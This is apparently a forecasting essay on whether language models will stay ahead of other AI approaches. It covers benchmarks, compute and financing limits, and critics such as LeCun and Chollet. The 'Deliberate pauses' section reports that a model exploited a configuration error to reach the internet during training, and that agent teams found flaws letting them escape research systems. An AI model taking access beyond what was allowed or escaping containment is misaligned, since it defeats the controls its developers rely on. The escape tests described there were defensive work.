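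By the spring of 2026, the best models had reached the limit of what METR could reliably measure. METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* warns that measurements above 16 hours are unreliable with the task suite it used. METR had expanded the suite from 170 tasks to 228 in January 2026, but only 31 of those would take a person eight hours or more, so few that a handful of lucky or unlucky results can move the estimate a long way. The shortage of long tasks also makes the estimate depend more on choices in the analysis. In March, METR reported that fixing one modeling mistake had cut recent models' estimated horizons by up to 20%, with less effect on older models.

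A model's horizon also depends heavily on the type of work. METR found similar horizons for mathematics and software, but horizons 40 to 100 times shorter for tasks that require looking at a screen to use a computer. It put the horizon of Claude 4.5 Sonnet, a 2025 model, at about two minutes for making coffee in the real world.

METR released new results in November 2026 in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026). The update adds much longer tasks and more open-ended ones, according to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026), which relays reporting by MIT Technology Review. Some abilities are still improving exponentially, but judgment is weaker. METR asked models to design new evaluations, and its staff scored them and found none useful. Models also did worse than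 people at rating philosophical arguments.

### Research-level mathematics

In early 2026, Claude Opus 4.5 scored below 10% on Tier 4 of FrontierMath, the hardest of the benchmark's four tiers, according to The Decoder's *Claude Fable 5 outpaces GPT-5.5 by 13 points on FrontierMath's toughest problems*. GPT-5.5 then reached about 75% and Claude Fable 5 reached 88% on a revised version of the tier. In September, OpenAI reported 98% for GPT-6 Astra, which leaves almost no room to measure further progress on the tier.

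OpenAI paid for much of FrontierMath and has had access to many of the problems, which is a reason to be careful with OpenAI's own scores. That access can't explain most of the gain, since Anthropic's model scored 88% without it.

The same models do much worse on ordinary office work. GPT-6 Astra scored 41.4% on AutomationBench, a test of professional tasks, according to OpenAI figures republished by the software company Vellum. Anthropic's *Claude Fable 5.2* reports 41.3% on the Remote Labor Index, which uses the kind of projects companies give to freelancers. That is about twice the score of the next-best model in Anthropic's table, but it means the model still failed most projects. Hong tried six models on real work from Epoch AI, and none of them, including the two that top Epoch AI's own index, met the standard it expects of an employee.

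Costs are also falling. OpenAI's *Introducing GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol* says that GPT-6.2 Astra scored 5.2 points higher than GPT-6 Astra on Agents' Last Exam, another test of professional work, at less than a third of the cost. Launch posts are advertisements, so it makes sense to discount the exact numbers, but even a somewhat smaller saving would be large for a period of under three months.

### Papers and money

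Research attention is hard to measure because the result depends on what counts as a paper about language models. Movva and colleagues (2023), in *Topics, Authors, and Institutions in Large Language Model Research*, searched computer science and statistics preprints for terms such as "language model" and found 16,979 papers from 2018 to 2023. In 2023, half of the first authors were moving in from parts of computer science outside language processing.

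A keyword search exaggerates how many people are trying to improve language models, since it also counts papers that criticize them or use them for convenience. It also misses work that companies don't publish. Movva and colleagues found that industry's share of language model papers fell in 2023, largely because Google and other big companies published less. So paper counts are reasonable evidence of what interests academics, but weak evidence of what the leading laboratories are doing.

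The money is much more lopsided in favor of language models. Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, said in November 2025 that the company expected to end the year with annualized revenue above $20 billion. Anthropic has since gone public, in what Newsroom America calls a blockbuster offering. In March 2025, OpenAI announced a funding round of up to $40 billion, more than 60 times the $600 million that Isomorphic Labs raised the same month. Isomorphic, a drug discovery company that grew out of the best-known AI system for biology, is one of the best-funded AI companies working on something other than language models. Spending on computation also favors language models, and most new data centers are built to train and run them.

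Some other approaches don't need much money. Google DeepMind trained GraphCast, its 2023 weather model, in about four weeks on 32 chips. A 60-to-1 funding ratio therefore doesn't mean that language models are 60 times as useful to science. With so much less funding, though, a rival that needs enormous training runs would have trouble paying for them before it had shown results.

### Where specialized systems are ahead

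AI weather forecasting uses specialized models rather than language models. Google DeepMind trained GenCast, published in December 2024, on about 40 years of global weather records. It uses the two most recent states of the atmosphere to generate many possible forecasts for the next 15 days. GenCast beat the main ensemble forecast of the European Centre for Medium-Range Weather Forecasts, then the best in the world, on 97.2% of 1,320 combinations of variable, altitude and lead time. Its successor, WeatherNext 2, came out in November 2025, and Google says it beats the previous version on nearly all variables and lead times.

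Protein structure prediction is the other famous case. A protein is a chain of amino acids that folds into a shape, and the shape largely determines its function. AlphaFold 2 won the field's blind prediction contest in 2020 with a median accuracy score of 92.4 out of 100, close to what laboratory experiments achieve. AlphaFold 3, released in 2024, also predicts how proteins fit together with DNA and drug-like molecules.

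These systems share many techniques with language models. AlphaFold and GenCast both use forms of attention. Meta's ESMFold is even closer because it is built on a network that learned by filling in hidden amino acids, much as a language model fills in missing words. It was faster than AlphaFold 2 but less accurate. ESMFold isn't an LLM under the rule that an LLM must have learned from a very large body of text.

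Skills this narrow don't threaten the forecast, any more than a Go program's do. A general model can also run a specialized one as a tool, like a calculator, which adds to what the general model can do. The forecast would be in doubt if a specialized model started to spread into other fields, but so far general models have been spreading into the specialists' fields instead.

### The mathematics olympiad

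At the International Mathematical Olympiad, a specialist system lost its advantage within a year. In July 2024 Google DeepMind entered AlphaProof and a separate geometry system. AlphaProof combines a language model with search and with reinforcement learning from AlphaZero, the company's chess and Go program, and writes proofs in a formal language called Lean. The two systems solved four of the six problems and scored 28 points out of 42, one short of a gold medal. People had to translate the problems into Lean first, and some solutions took up to three days, compared with the nine hours human contestants get in total.

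A year later, Google DeepMind used a version of Gemini, its general model, which read the problems and wrote its proofs in English within the contest's time limit. It solved five of the six problems and scored 35 points, enough for gold. OpenAI reported the same score for an experimental general model, but hired its own graders. In 2026 the leading models solved problems well beyond olympiad level, as the FrontierMath results show.

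Formal provers kept improving. Aristotle, from the company Harmonic, also solved five of the six problems in 2025, with proofs in Lean. But specialized systems were no longer the only ones that could solve such problems.

General models caught up with specialist models partly by adopting their method of reinforcement learning on checkable problems. This method should work in any field where problems fit into text and good automatic checks exist. It is less likely to work for weather forecasting, where the data consist of billions of measurements. Language models probably won't replace the weather model GenCast in the next few years, but they don't need to in order to lead AI research.

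### Do the tests favor language models?

This evidence is partly circular, because researchers write tests for the systems they have, which are language models. Epoch AI acknowledges that a highly specialized model can get a low ECI score despite being very capable in its own field. A model also needs results on at least four tests to get a score, so a system that learned from video and couldn't read would not get one.

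*General capability—and capabilities generally—have no good y-axis* goes further and argues that models influence which tests people write and keep using, so the ECI and METR's time horizons could both show an acceleration in 2024 because of a shared flaw in measurement. In *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, Naam argues that tests a computer can grade exaggerate what models can do because they leave out the messy work that people do all day.

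Naam has a strong case, but most of his evidence is about how language models compare with people, while the forecast is about how they compare with other AI systems. If a model scores 98% in mathematics but fails at an ordinary week's work, there is good reason to doubt that it will soon replace staff. That failure doesn't put any other kind of AI system in the lead, because none of them can do the work either.

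Language models also do well on tasks that weren't designed with them in mind. These tasks are a better test of their lead, and the results suggest that it doesn't come only from convenient tests. ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* describes a test in which a system has to explore an unfamiliar environment and work out the goal, and language models lead there too. Anthropic reports that Fable 5.2 scored 64.9% on RoboDojo, which simulates a two-armed robot, and beat most systems built specifically to control robots.

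The objection is partly right. These tests can show that language models are ahead of every other system tested, but they would be slow to reveal a rival whose early strengths lay elsewhere. A company with a much better way to learn from video might get mediocre results on everything Epoch AI tracks until it was nearly ready to take the lead.

### Language models as AI researchers

Language models do a growing share of the work of improving language models. OpenAI's *Research acceleration* estimates that its agents completed 46% of research tasks that would take a person two to four hours in October 2026, up from 23% in March. For tasks of four to eight hours, the figure rose from 13% to 35%. The median OpenAI researcher used $2,400 worth of the agents' help a day in October, at list prices. Asked what they would give up to keep the best agents for three months, researchers gave a median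 answer of 30% of their team's computation.

These figures also support Naam. If agents succeed on 46% of tasks lasting two to four hours, their 50% horizon on OpenAI's real work is probably around two or three hours, compared with about 16 hours for the best models on METR's older suite. Results also vary widely by type of work. Agents succeeded 79% of the time at monitoring training runs, but only 25% of the time at writing code for the systems that run finished models. TechRadar's *OpenAI claims AI agents now complete nearly half of two-to-four-hour research tasks* adds that work that looks finished can contain mistakes that take people a lot of effort to fix.

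METR got unusual access to Anthropic and estimated that AI might be speeding up AI progress there by a factor of about two, Newsroom America reports. Outsiders can't really check this estimate. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) says that Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR had found most informative, and that much of it was open to more than one interpretation.

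A smaller, publicly available result comes from METR's *Measuring AI Uplift on a Fixed Research Task* (2026). Participants had eight hours to make a training script run faster, using either Claude Opus 4.6 or Claude Fable 5. Those using Fable 5 needed only about 4.4 hours to match what the others achieved in eight, which is a big difference for models Anthropic released four months apart. But this was a pilot on one task, and a script's speed is very easy to check.

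Most of this help goes to whatever method a laboratory already uses. For example, in AlphaEvolve, which Google DeepMind announced in 2025, Gemini models propose changes to a program, an automatic test scores each version, and the models then build on the best ones. AlphaEvolve sped up an important operation in Gemini's training by 23%, which cut total training time by about 1%. An agent like this can make a transformer more efficient to train. Finding the transformer's successor would require a test that identifies promising ideas while they still perform badly, and nobody has one. METR also found that models are weakest at choosing what to work on. Over the next year or two, AI research agents will therefore probably prolong the lead of language models.

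Whether language models will still lead in five years is less clear, because agents also make it cheaper to try strange ideas, including ideas from people who could never have hired a team of engineers. The rule of thumb from the Astral Codex Ten essay gave a 36% chance of another advance as large as LLMs within five years. If the whole field did ten years' worth of research in that time, the same rule would give 10/19, or about 53%. That is almost certainly too high, since large experiments still need chips and time, and the speed-up so far is mostly in engineering. Still, a laboratory whose models became good at choosing research directions would have the best language models in the world and also the best chance of developing something that replaces them.

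## Could shortages or deliberate slowdowns stop the scaling within a few years?

Shortages will probably slow the growth of training computation before 2030, perhaps from 2028, but they are unlikely to stop it. Chips, memory and money look like tighter limits than training text. Companies have also slowed down on purpose, though OpenAI's best-known pause lasted only 11 days.

### The trend that has to continue

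Epoch AI estimates that the computation used to train the largest language models has grown about fivefold a year since 2020, with a likely range of fourfold to sixfold. The largest publicly known training run, for Grok 4 (July 2025), used about 5 × 10^26 arithmetic operations. Companies publish little about their training, so larger runs may well have happened since.

Epoch AI's *AI in 2030*, which Google DeepMind commissioned, projects that training compute will grow by a factor of four to five each year and that training runs will reach about 10^29 operations by 2030, 200 times as many as Grok 4 used. Reaching that size by the start of 2030 would require growth by a factor of only about 3.2 a year, so the projection leaves some room for delays. An earlier Epoch AI analysis, *Can AI Scaling Continue Through 2030?*, considered electricity, chips, data and latency within a training run, and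 concluded that a run of 2 × 10^29 operations would likely be feasible by 2030.

### Running out of text

A larger model needs more text to learn from. Epoch AI estimates that there are between 100 trillion and 1,000 trillion tokens of public human writing. At the ratio of 20 tokens per parameter described earlier, a training run of 10^29 operations would use about 580 trillion tokens, which is more than the low estimate and over half of the high one. Epoch AI thinks the largest runs could use up public text before 2030, and possibly before 2027. Companies that train small models for longer will run out sooner.

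Developers have two ways to get more training data. They could use images, audio and video, which might increase the stock tenfold or more, though nobody knows whether these would improve the most valuable abilities as much as text does. They can also use reinforcement learning, which turns the model's own attempts at problems into training data. By one estimate that Epoch AI cites, DeepSeek got trillions of tokens of attempts from tens of millions of tokens of human-written problems when it trained R1.

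This method needs good problems with reliable checks, and these are scarce. Programming has plenty of them, but running a business has very few. Epoch AI also mentions early evidence that models mostly generate data close to what they can already do. If so, practice might add little that is new. The text limit will probably affect pretraining within the next three years, but companies can still use their computation elsewhere, which would make progress more uneven between subjects.

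### Chips and memory

To write a token, a chip has to read the model's parameters from memory, so AI chips have stacks of very fast memory beside the processor. This memory's share of the component cost of AI chips rose from 52% in early 2024 to 63% at the end of 2025, according to Epoch AI. The three main suppliers have effectively sold out, and Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI chip components explorer* forecasts that the shortage will last through 2027.

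The supply of chips is still growing fast, but more slowly than the largest training runs. Epoch AI finds that the computing power of the chips sold each quarter has grown about 2.5-fold a year since 2024, down from roughly sixfold in 2023. The leading laboratories have increased their computing power faster than this by taking a larger share of the total.

OpenAI and Anthropic can't keep increasing their computing power faster than the world's total for long. Epoch AI's *Frontier labs don't use most AI compute (yet)* (2026) estimates that the two companies together had 15–20% of the world's working AI computing power at the end of 2025. If they start at 20% and quadruple their computing power every year while the world's total triples, they will have around 80% within five years. If the world's total grows only 2.5 times a year, in line with the newer sales figures, they will reach that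 share in about three years, around the end of 2028.

From then on, the laboratories could grow only about as fast as the chip supply. Epoch AI calculates that keeping up fourfold growth would require the world to more than double its spending on AI infrastructure every year, which it considers feasible only if AI starts to dramatically accelerate economic growth. It still expects progress to continue, because chips would keep improving and companies would keep adding them. The limit on chip supply is the best argument that scaling will slow within the forecast period.

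### Electricity and construction

The largest training runs of 2030 will likely draw 4 to 16 gigawatts, according to research by Epoch AI and EPRI, an electricity research institute. Anthropic and Amazon's New Carlisle site, one of the largest today, has a capacity of about 1.1 gigawatts. Almost no single power plant produces as much as 10 gigawatts. Developers can build their own gas, solar and battery plants, and they can split a run between several sites, as Google has already done. But Epoch AI says runs beyond a few gigawatts might still be logistically impossible by 2030.

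The data centers completed so far are large enough to sustain the trend. Epoch AI estimates that Colossus 2, built by Elon Musk's xAI, has the computing power of about 1.1 million Nvidia H100 chips. If it averaged a third of its top speed for 100 days, it could perform about 6 × 10^27 operations, 12 times as many as training Grok 4 took. At fourfold growth a year, the largest training run would reach that size in the spring of 2027.

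Growth in the largest sites may then pause briefly. Epoch AI finds that the capacity of the largest single site has grown 3.3 times a year, but expects nobody to build one meaningfully larger than Colossus 2 until the second half of 2027. Two sites with more than three times its capacity should follow by early 2028. But construction often runs late. *Follow the CAPEX* (Fitzgerald, 2026) reports that Microsoft cut its 2026 spending plan by $5 billion because other companies were late delivering capacity.

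### How long a run can take

A company short of chips could train longer on the ones it has. But if a run takes too long, a competitor can start later with better chips and methods and finish with a better model. Epoch AI says frontier runs seem to have settled at around two months. Stretching them to six months would triple the computation, a one-time gain that is smaller than one year's growth at the current rate.

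Adding chips can also speed up a run only so far. Each training step depends on the one before, and the chips have to exchange results. With enough chips, they spend more time moving data than doing arithmetic. According to Longterm Wiki's summary of another Epoch AI paper, this makes runs inefficient beyond about 2 × 10^28 operations on existing hardware, with a hard limit near 2 × 10^31. At fourfold growth from Grok 4, the largest run would reach the first figure in early 2028 and the second in 2033, after the forecast period ends. Processing more data in each step should help.

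### What the largest run might cost in 2029

If the largest training run grows fourfold every year from Grok 4's 5 × 10^26 operations, it will take about 1.3 × 10^29 operations by mid-2029, four years after Grok 4.

An H100 can perform about 2 × 10^15 operations a second at the low precision Epoch AI uses for these comparisons. At a third of that speed, one chip performs about 5.7 × 10^21 operations in 100 days. The run therefore needs the equivalent of 22 million H100s, slightly more than the industry had sold by the end of 2025.

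New Carlisle cost about $35 billion for the equivalent of 700,000 H100s, or $50,000 per H100-equivalent. If the price of computing power falls by a factor of 1.3 every year, as it has for AI chips, each H100-equivalent would cost about $23,000 by 2029, and the hardware and buildings for the run would cost about $510 billion. This estimate may be too high. PYMNTS's *AI Supercomputers May Run Into Power Constraints by 2030* reports an Epoch AI projection, based on past trends, that the leading system in June 2030 will cost $200 billion.

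No company would buy all this for a single run. Spread over five years, $510 billion is $102 billion a year, and interest at 7% adds about $36 billion in the first year. If the company spends the same amount on computation for its users, it needs about $280 billion in annual revenue to cover both, excluding salaries.

Anthropic's revenue was running at more than $47 billion a year in May 2026, so it would have to grow by a factor of about 1.8 each year to get there. It has recently grown much faster than that. But the revenue needed depends heavily on how fast the largest run is assumed to grow. If the run grew fivefold a year, the company would need nearly $700 billion.

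### Who pays before the revenue arrives

Amazon, Alphabet, Microsoft and Meta spent more than $210 billion on capital investment in the third quarter of 2026, up 84% from a year earlier, according to Fitzgerald. They plan to spend $720–740 billion over the full year.

Some big technology companies now spend more than they earn. Alphabet, Amazon and Meta had a combined free cash flow of -$45.2 billion in the quarter, down from $36.4 billion a year earlier, according to Financial Times figures in Finance.ua's *Техногиганты потеряли $900 млрд капитализации из-за ИИ*. Alphabet's shares then had a record fall that erased nearly $500 billion in market value, as Love and Soper (2026) report in *Big tech's $750 billion AI bet faces strain with slowing core growth*.

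Analysts expect spending to level off at about $1.1 trillion a year from 2027 to 2030, according to the consensus in Vanguard's *Hyperscaler capital expenditures (actual and consensus)*. If spending is flat and a dollar buys only 1.3 times as much computing power each year as the year before, the computing power companies add each year will also grow only 1.3 times, about half the recent rate. The laboratories would then run out of room to grow even sooner. However, forecasts that far ahead are not very reliable. Even the four companies' plans for 2026, which totaled about $640 billion in January of that year, had risen by at least $80 billion by July.

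Lenders have also been surprisingly willing to finance AI compute. Epoch AI's *Will financing bottleneck AI compute?* (2026) traces nearly $50 billion of debt for a construction program that Anthropic announced when its revenue was below $9 billion a year. Google and the chip company Broadcom agreed to cover part of the losses if payments stopped. In the chip deal, investors accepted 5.75% interest on most of the debt that Broadcom guaranteed and demanded 8.5% on the riskier part that it did not guarantee. Epoch AI concludes that financing is unlikely to be the immediate limit, which seems right for 2027. But the arrangement relies on guarantors with money to spare, and by late 2026 Google's parent company was spending more than it took in.

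### The case for a slowdown from 2027

If Ord is right that most further gains will have to come from longer reasoning, these shortages will hurt more, because companies will need more computation for each answer while chips are scarce.

Epoch AI's *Is a compute crunch coming?* (2026) estimates that demand for tokens is already growing about tenfold a year, while the capacity to produce them is growing 3.4-fold, though its demand figures are rough. In the spring of 2026, Anthropic made subscribers' usage limits run out faster at peak hours. OpenAI began closing its video generator, Sora, as demand for its coding assistant surged, according to Scientific American's *What is the AI compute crunch*. When chips are this scarce, a company that uses them for training has to turn away paying customers.

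*Slowdown After 2028*, a forum essay, goes further and argues that training computation will grow three to four times more slowly after 2027–2029, around the time natural text runs out. If reasoning training then fails to produce new general abilities, repeating the scaling since ChatGPT, which took about six years, could take 20 to 25 years.

Epoch AI replied to Ord that reasoning takes less computing power over time, and it has since added evidence for this. Its *AI scaling* reports that the world's capacity to run AI agents grew 4.6-fold in a year, while raw computing power grew only 2.6-fold.

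This answers only part of the objection. Falling costs quickly make existing abilities widely available, but laboratories working on harder problems must pay for the longest reasoning and the largest models before they get cheap. A slowdown therefore seems likely, though 2028 or 2029 is a better guess than 2027 because the leading laboratories can still take a larger share of the world's chips and some very large sites are due to open.

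A slowdown could be quite severe without ending progress from scale. If growth in training compute fell from fourfold to twofold a year in mid-2027, the largest run in mid-2029 would take about 3 × 10^28 operations. That is a quarter of the figure calculated above, but still 64 times the compute used to train Grok 4.

### Deliberate pauses

In September 2026, OpenAI stopped training and evaluating its most capable models after one of them exploited a configuration error and gained limited internet access. It resumed on October 1 after barring internet access during frontier training, according to NDTV's *OpenAI Resumes Training AI Models Without Internet After Cyber Incidents*. During the pause, OpenAI had teams of agents try to break out of its research systems. The agents found previously unknown flaws that let them escape and reach the internet, according to Asianet Newsable's *OpenAI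 Resumes Advanced AI Training Following Security Strengthenings*.

The pause lasted 11 days. Training computation that grows fourfold a year increases by about 4% in that time. Anthropic also paused some of its training in 2026, and some people called for the whole industry to pace development. By December, neither the pauses nor the calls had visibly changed the trend. Both companies had newer models at the top of the rankings, and Epoch AI found in November that Anthropic's spending on computation was growing fourfold a year and OpenAI's threefold.

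A longer pause is possible, especially after a worse incident. A year without larger training runs would leave training computation at a quarter of its projected level, which would matter far more than any construction delay. But a company that paused alone would risk losing customers to competitors, so a year-long pause would probably require an agreement between the main companies or a government order.

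### What would happen if scaling stopped

If scaling stopped, any rival to language models would still have to outperform the best existing ones, and it would face most of the same shortages. A system that learns from video also needs chips, memory and electricity, and its developers would have to raise money from investors who had just lost money on AI. Running out of text would limit language models more than a system that learns from video, but developers already train language models on video too.

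Progress on language models would also continue for a while. Companies could use a fixed stock of chips to test better training methods and replace old chips with faster ones. After GPT-4.5 disappointed, OpenAI changed how it trained its language models but kept building them.

A government limit could change this, depending on how officials wrote it. A cap on training computation would restrict language models first and could favor a method that needs much less of it. A limit based on what a system can do would also apply to a rival method once it became competitive.

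A long stall would still help the alternatives, because laboratories would give up less by moving researchers and chips to them. But someone would then have to find a method that works, scale it up and overtake models that have had years of refinement. If the stall began in 2028 or 2029, little time would remain for that before the forecast period ends.

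## What do critics say language models cannot do, and how have those claims fared?

Critics have been mostly wrong that language models cannot reason or plan, but mostly right that the models are unreliable and stop learning once training ends. These weaknesses matter more for whether AI reaches human level than for which systems lead over the next few years, because no rival has overcome them either.

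### Do mistakes pile up?

Yann LeCun, a pioneer of neural networks who was for years Meta's chief AI scientist, argues that language models are doomed because they write one token at a time. If each token has a probability e of taking the answer outside the set of acceptable answers, an answer of n tokens is right with probability (1 − e)^n. When e is 0.001, that probability is about 37% for 1,000 tokens and about one in 22,000 for 10,000 tokens. Training can make e smaller, but the probability still falls toward zero as the answer gets longer. In his slides for a New York University seminar, LeCun concluded that such models "cannot be made factual, non-toxic, etc.", according to PPC Land's *LeCun calls auto-regressive LLMs doomed at NYU seminar*.

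The arithmetic is correct, but it depends on three assumptions, which Miranda (2026) lists in *Autoregressive Models + LLMs Exponential Error-Compounding Argument*. The error rate has to be the same at every position, errors have to be independent, and the model must never recover from one. In a 2024 interview, LeCun himself called independence a strong assumption, as Sawtell-Rickson (2025) notes in *Autoregressive Errors are Independent?*

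Dropping the third assumption changes the result most. Suppose a model goes off course at one token in 1,000, as before, but then has a 1% chance at each token of getting back on course. As the answer gets longer, the share of the time it is on course levels off at 0.01/(0.01 + 0.001), or about 91%.

Early chat models rarely recovered from their own mistakes. They had learned from published text, in which authors have usually removed their mistakes, so a model that made an illegal chess move would carry on as if the move were legal. Reinforcement learning changed this because the model trains on its own attempts, and an attempt in which it catches and fixes a mistake can still earn the reward. Reasoning models now often write that an approach is wrong and start again. *Shattering the Autoregressive Curse* (2026) still holds that a model can't roll back an early error by itself. The wrong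 tokens do stay in the text, but the model can stop relying on them.

The formula also implies that longer answers should be worse, yet the model that Khatri and colleagues trained did better when it could write up to 32,000 tokens. If each token had a 0.001 chance of being wrong and the model could not recover from errors, the chance of getting all 32,000 tokens right would be about one in 80 trillion.

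Some tokens also matter much more than others. *Beyond Exponential Decay* (Arbuzov, Dong and colleagues, 2025) cites measurements suggesting that only 5–10% of tokens really depend on distant context. This helps with long answers only if the number of crucial tokens grows more slowly than the answer. If a model makes an average of one error per 1,000 tokens, the chance of an error-free answer of that length is about 37%, whether the risk is spread over all 1,000 tokens or concentrated in 90 of them. If a 10,000-token answer still had only 90 crucial tokens, the chance would stay at 37%. If their number grew with the square root of the length, it would be about 4%. The paper does not fit its model to data, so this is a plausible explanation rather than a measurement.

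Errors can also make later errors more likely. *Why Exposure Bias Matters* (2022) found this kind of accumulation in older language models. *When Can LLM Reasoning Reliably Reuse Intermediate Results?* (2026) roughly models the failure rate at step t as q(1 + c)^(t−1), where q is the failure rate at the first step and c is the effect of earlier errors on later ones. If both were 0.001, the failure rate would rise from 0.1% to about 0.27% by step 1,000. These values are illustrative, since nobody has fitted this formula either.

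LeCun's argument is strongest for long, exact procedures with no error checking. One example is the Tower of Hanoi, a puzzle about moving a stack of disks between pegs without putting a larger disk on a smaller one. Researchers at Apple found in 2025 that models could solve it with a few disks but failed completely with more. Gary Marcus, a cognitive scientist and longtime critic of language models, discusses this result in *Even more good news for the future of neurosymbolic AI*. Ten disks take at least 1,023 moves, so a model that gets 99% of moves right and never corrects itself would almost always fail. A model that can run code could avoid the problem by writing a short program to generate the moves.

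Reasoning models have disproved the claim that writing token by token makes long answers hopeless. A weaker version of the claim still holds for long tasks in which mistakes go undetected. This limits how much work people can hand over to language models, but a rival approach would have an advantage only if it were better at detecting its own mistakes.

### LeCun's four missing abilities

LeCun made a broader case at the World Economic Forum's *Debating Technology* session. He said that language models lacked four abilities he considered essential to intelligent behavior: understanding the physical world, persistent memory, reasoning, and complex planning. He described efforts to add them as bolting warts onto the models.

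The claim that language models cannot reason has fared worst. They have since won gold at the mathematics olympiad and solved nearly all the problems in FrontierMath's hardest tier. A critic can say that this isn't what people mean by reasoning, but then the claim can no longer be used to predict which problems a model will fail to solve.

The claim about planning is also much weaker than it was. Models can now finish some software tasks that take skilled people many hours, which requires at least some planning. They are still worse at choosing which goals to pursue. The forum essay *Unsolved research problems on the road to AGI* goes further than LeCun and claims that language models have made no progress on hierarchical planning, generalization, reliability and three other problems. That is hard to defend after the results of 2026, though it would be reasonable to say that most of the six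 problems remain unsolved.

The evidence on memory is mixed. A model can keep notes and read them later, which helps a great deal within a task, but its parameters don't change as it works.

LeCun's claim about the physical world has held up best. A language model can give a probability to every token in its vocabulary, but nobody can list every possible next frame of a video, and LeCun called predicting video this way "completely intractable". He also compares the amount of data that models and children learn from. The Decoder reports that a large model might train on 30 trillion words, which would take a person half a million years to read. A four-year-old has taken in a similar amount of data, about 10^14 bytes, through the eyes, but the child learned in a few months that things fall and that objects still exist when out of sight.

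The comparison is less striking than it sounds, because most of what a child sees is almost the same as a moment earlier. Some models can generate many possible futures for a physical system without listing them all, as GenCast does with the weather. But robots still can't match a cat, to use LeCun's example, and METR found a much shorter time horizon for making coffee than for writing software.

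A system that learned from video how the physical world works might become a serious rival to language models within the next few years. The evidence so far doesn't favor such a system, since Anthropic reports that its language model beat most specialized robot controllers in simulation.

### Chollet and the ARC-AGI tests

In 2019, the AI researcher François Chollet proposed measuring a system's intelligence by how efficiently it learns new skills. He argued that skill at a task is not itself intelligence, because a developer can give a system that skill with enough data or practice. On this view, a model that passes a law exam after training on thousands of similar exams has shown little intelligence.

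Chollet designed a test, ARC-AGI-1, around this idea. Each task shows a few pairs of colored grids, in which a hidden rule, such as filling in every enclosed shape, turns the first grid into the second. The test taker has to work out the rule and apply it to a new grid. The tasks are all different, and solving them takes almost no knowledge beyond simple ideas about objects, shapes and counting.

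Progress was slow at first. The best entry in a 2020 competition solved about 20% of the private tasks by searching through combinations of handwritten operations, according to the ARC Prize Foundation's *ARC-AGI-3* (2026). In 2024, an entry reached 53.5% with test-time training, which trains a model on a task's examples before it answers. OpenAI's reasoning models then made rapid progress. Language models without reasoning training still did poorly on ARC-AGI-1 in March 2026, so Chollet seems to have been right that scaling pretraining alone would not be enough.

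The foundation released a harder version, ARC-AGI-2, in March 2025. It uses the same grids, but each task needs several steps of reasoning and takes people about five minutes, up from 30 seconds. The best entry in that year's competition scored 24%, using a small model with 4 billion parameters. *ARC Prize 2025* (2026) reports that some networks with only 7 million parameters and no pretraining also became competitive. This supports Chollet's view that learning efficiently doesn't require a huge store of knowledge. But these networks only solve grid puzzles, so they don't compete with language models on general capability.

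High scores on the first two tests may also exaggerate what models can do. A developer can have a model write millions of similar puzzles, solve them, check the answers and train on the successful attempts. The foundation believes that something like this happened, deliberately or not. When the foundation tested Google's Gemini 3 Deep Think, the model's reasoning correctly matched ARC's number codes to colors, such as 3 to green, although the prompt had not mentioned ARC or explained the codes.

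ARC-AGI-3, released in March 2026, replaces the puzzles with small games on a grid of 64 by 64 cells. The player gets no instructions and has to discover the controls, the rules and the goal by trying things. The score depends on the number of actions, so guessing blindly lowers it. If a person needs 10 actions for a level, a model that needs 20 gets (10/20)², or 25%, for that level, and a model that needs 100 gets 1%.

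OpenAI estimates that the average tester would have scored 48% on the public games, even though every game is solvable. The foundation required only that at least two of the ten people who tried a game finish it, and it based the target number of actions on relatively efficient players.

At launch, the best language model scored 0.5%. In July, GPT-5.6 Sol scored 7.8%. In September, GPT-6 Astra scored either 62.7% or 99.9%, depending on the software around the model.

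### How much did the harness contribute?

A harness is the software that passes a model its observations and carries out its actions. ARC Prize kept its standard harness simple because a developer can put human knowledge of the games into a more elaborate one. With one elaborate harness, Claude Opus 4.6 scored 97.1% on one game, and 0% without it. On another game, it scored 0% either way. A purpose-built system on ARC Prize's *ARC-AGI Community Leaderboard* has a self-reported score of 100% on the public games, but that score is not evidence of general ability.

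In *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026), OpenAI argued that the standard harness was too simple. According to the company, the harness discarded the model's private reasoning after every action, so the model had to work out the game again each turn. The model could see its past moves and some brief notes, but not the thinking behind them. Once the history exceeded 175,000 characters, the harness also dropped the oldest messages.

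OpenAI changed both settings, keeping the model's private reasoning and summarizing older material instead of dropping it, a process it calls compaction. GPT-5.6 Sol's score on the public games rose from 13.3% to 38.3%, and the model wrote about a sixth as many tokens. OpenAI was testing its own model, but both changes match how its products normally work, and neither gives the model hints about the games.

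When Astra came out, ARC Prize tested it with its standard harness and with a second one, the Provider Adapter, which lets the model use these features. The scores on the semi-private games, which developers can't download, were:

| Astra's reasoning setting | Standard harness | Provider Adapter |
|---|---|---|
| None | 35.2% | 96.7% |
| Low | 17.5% | 98.0% |
| Medium | 38.6% | 98.4% |
| High | 54.8% | 99.9% |
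| Extra high | 59.3% | 98.4% |
| Maximum | 62.7% | 98.6% |

The harness made a bigger difference than the amount of reasoning. With reasoning turned off in the Provider Adapter, Astra scored 34 points higher than at maximum reasoning in the standard harness, as The Next Web points out in *OpenAI’s AGI number came from a harness, not the model*. When both models used the same harness, Astra scored 62.7% and GPT-5.6 Sol scored 7.8%, which is a huge improvement. Many news reports instead compared Sol's 7.8% with the 99.9% Astra scored in a different harness.

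The 99.9% result is more informative for Chollet's question. A person playing a new game remembers what they were thinking a minute ago, so letting the model keep its reasoning makes the test more like the human one. The 62.7% result is better for comparing models from different companies.

Astra also learned efficiently, needing fewer actions than the median person on 96% of levels when it used the Provider Adapter at maximum reasoning. Before launching the test, ARC Prize had wrongly expected models to need many more actions than people, even in games they could finish. But Astra's 99.9% run cost $18,817 for 55 games, or about $340 each, while ARC Prize paid its human testers about $13 per game attempted, plus $5 per game finished.

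Chollet's distinction between skill and intelligence still makes sense, but these results greatly weaken the case that language models have only skill. Some doubt remains because outsiders can't easily tell whether OpenAI trained Astra on similar games, a problem that also affected the earlier tests, and because the games are small and predictable, with fixed goals. ARC Prize says it is not claiming that Astra is AGI.

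These doubts are much more about whether language models can reach human-level AI than about whether they will stay at the leading edge of AI research. Language models' scores rose from almost zero to near-perfect in about six months on a test meant to expose their weaknesses, and no other kind of system overtook them during that time.

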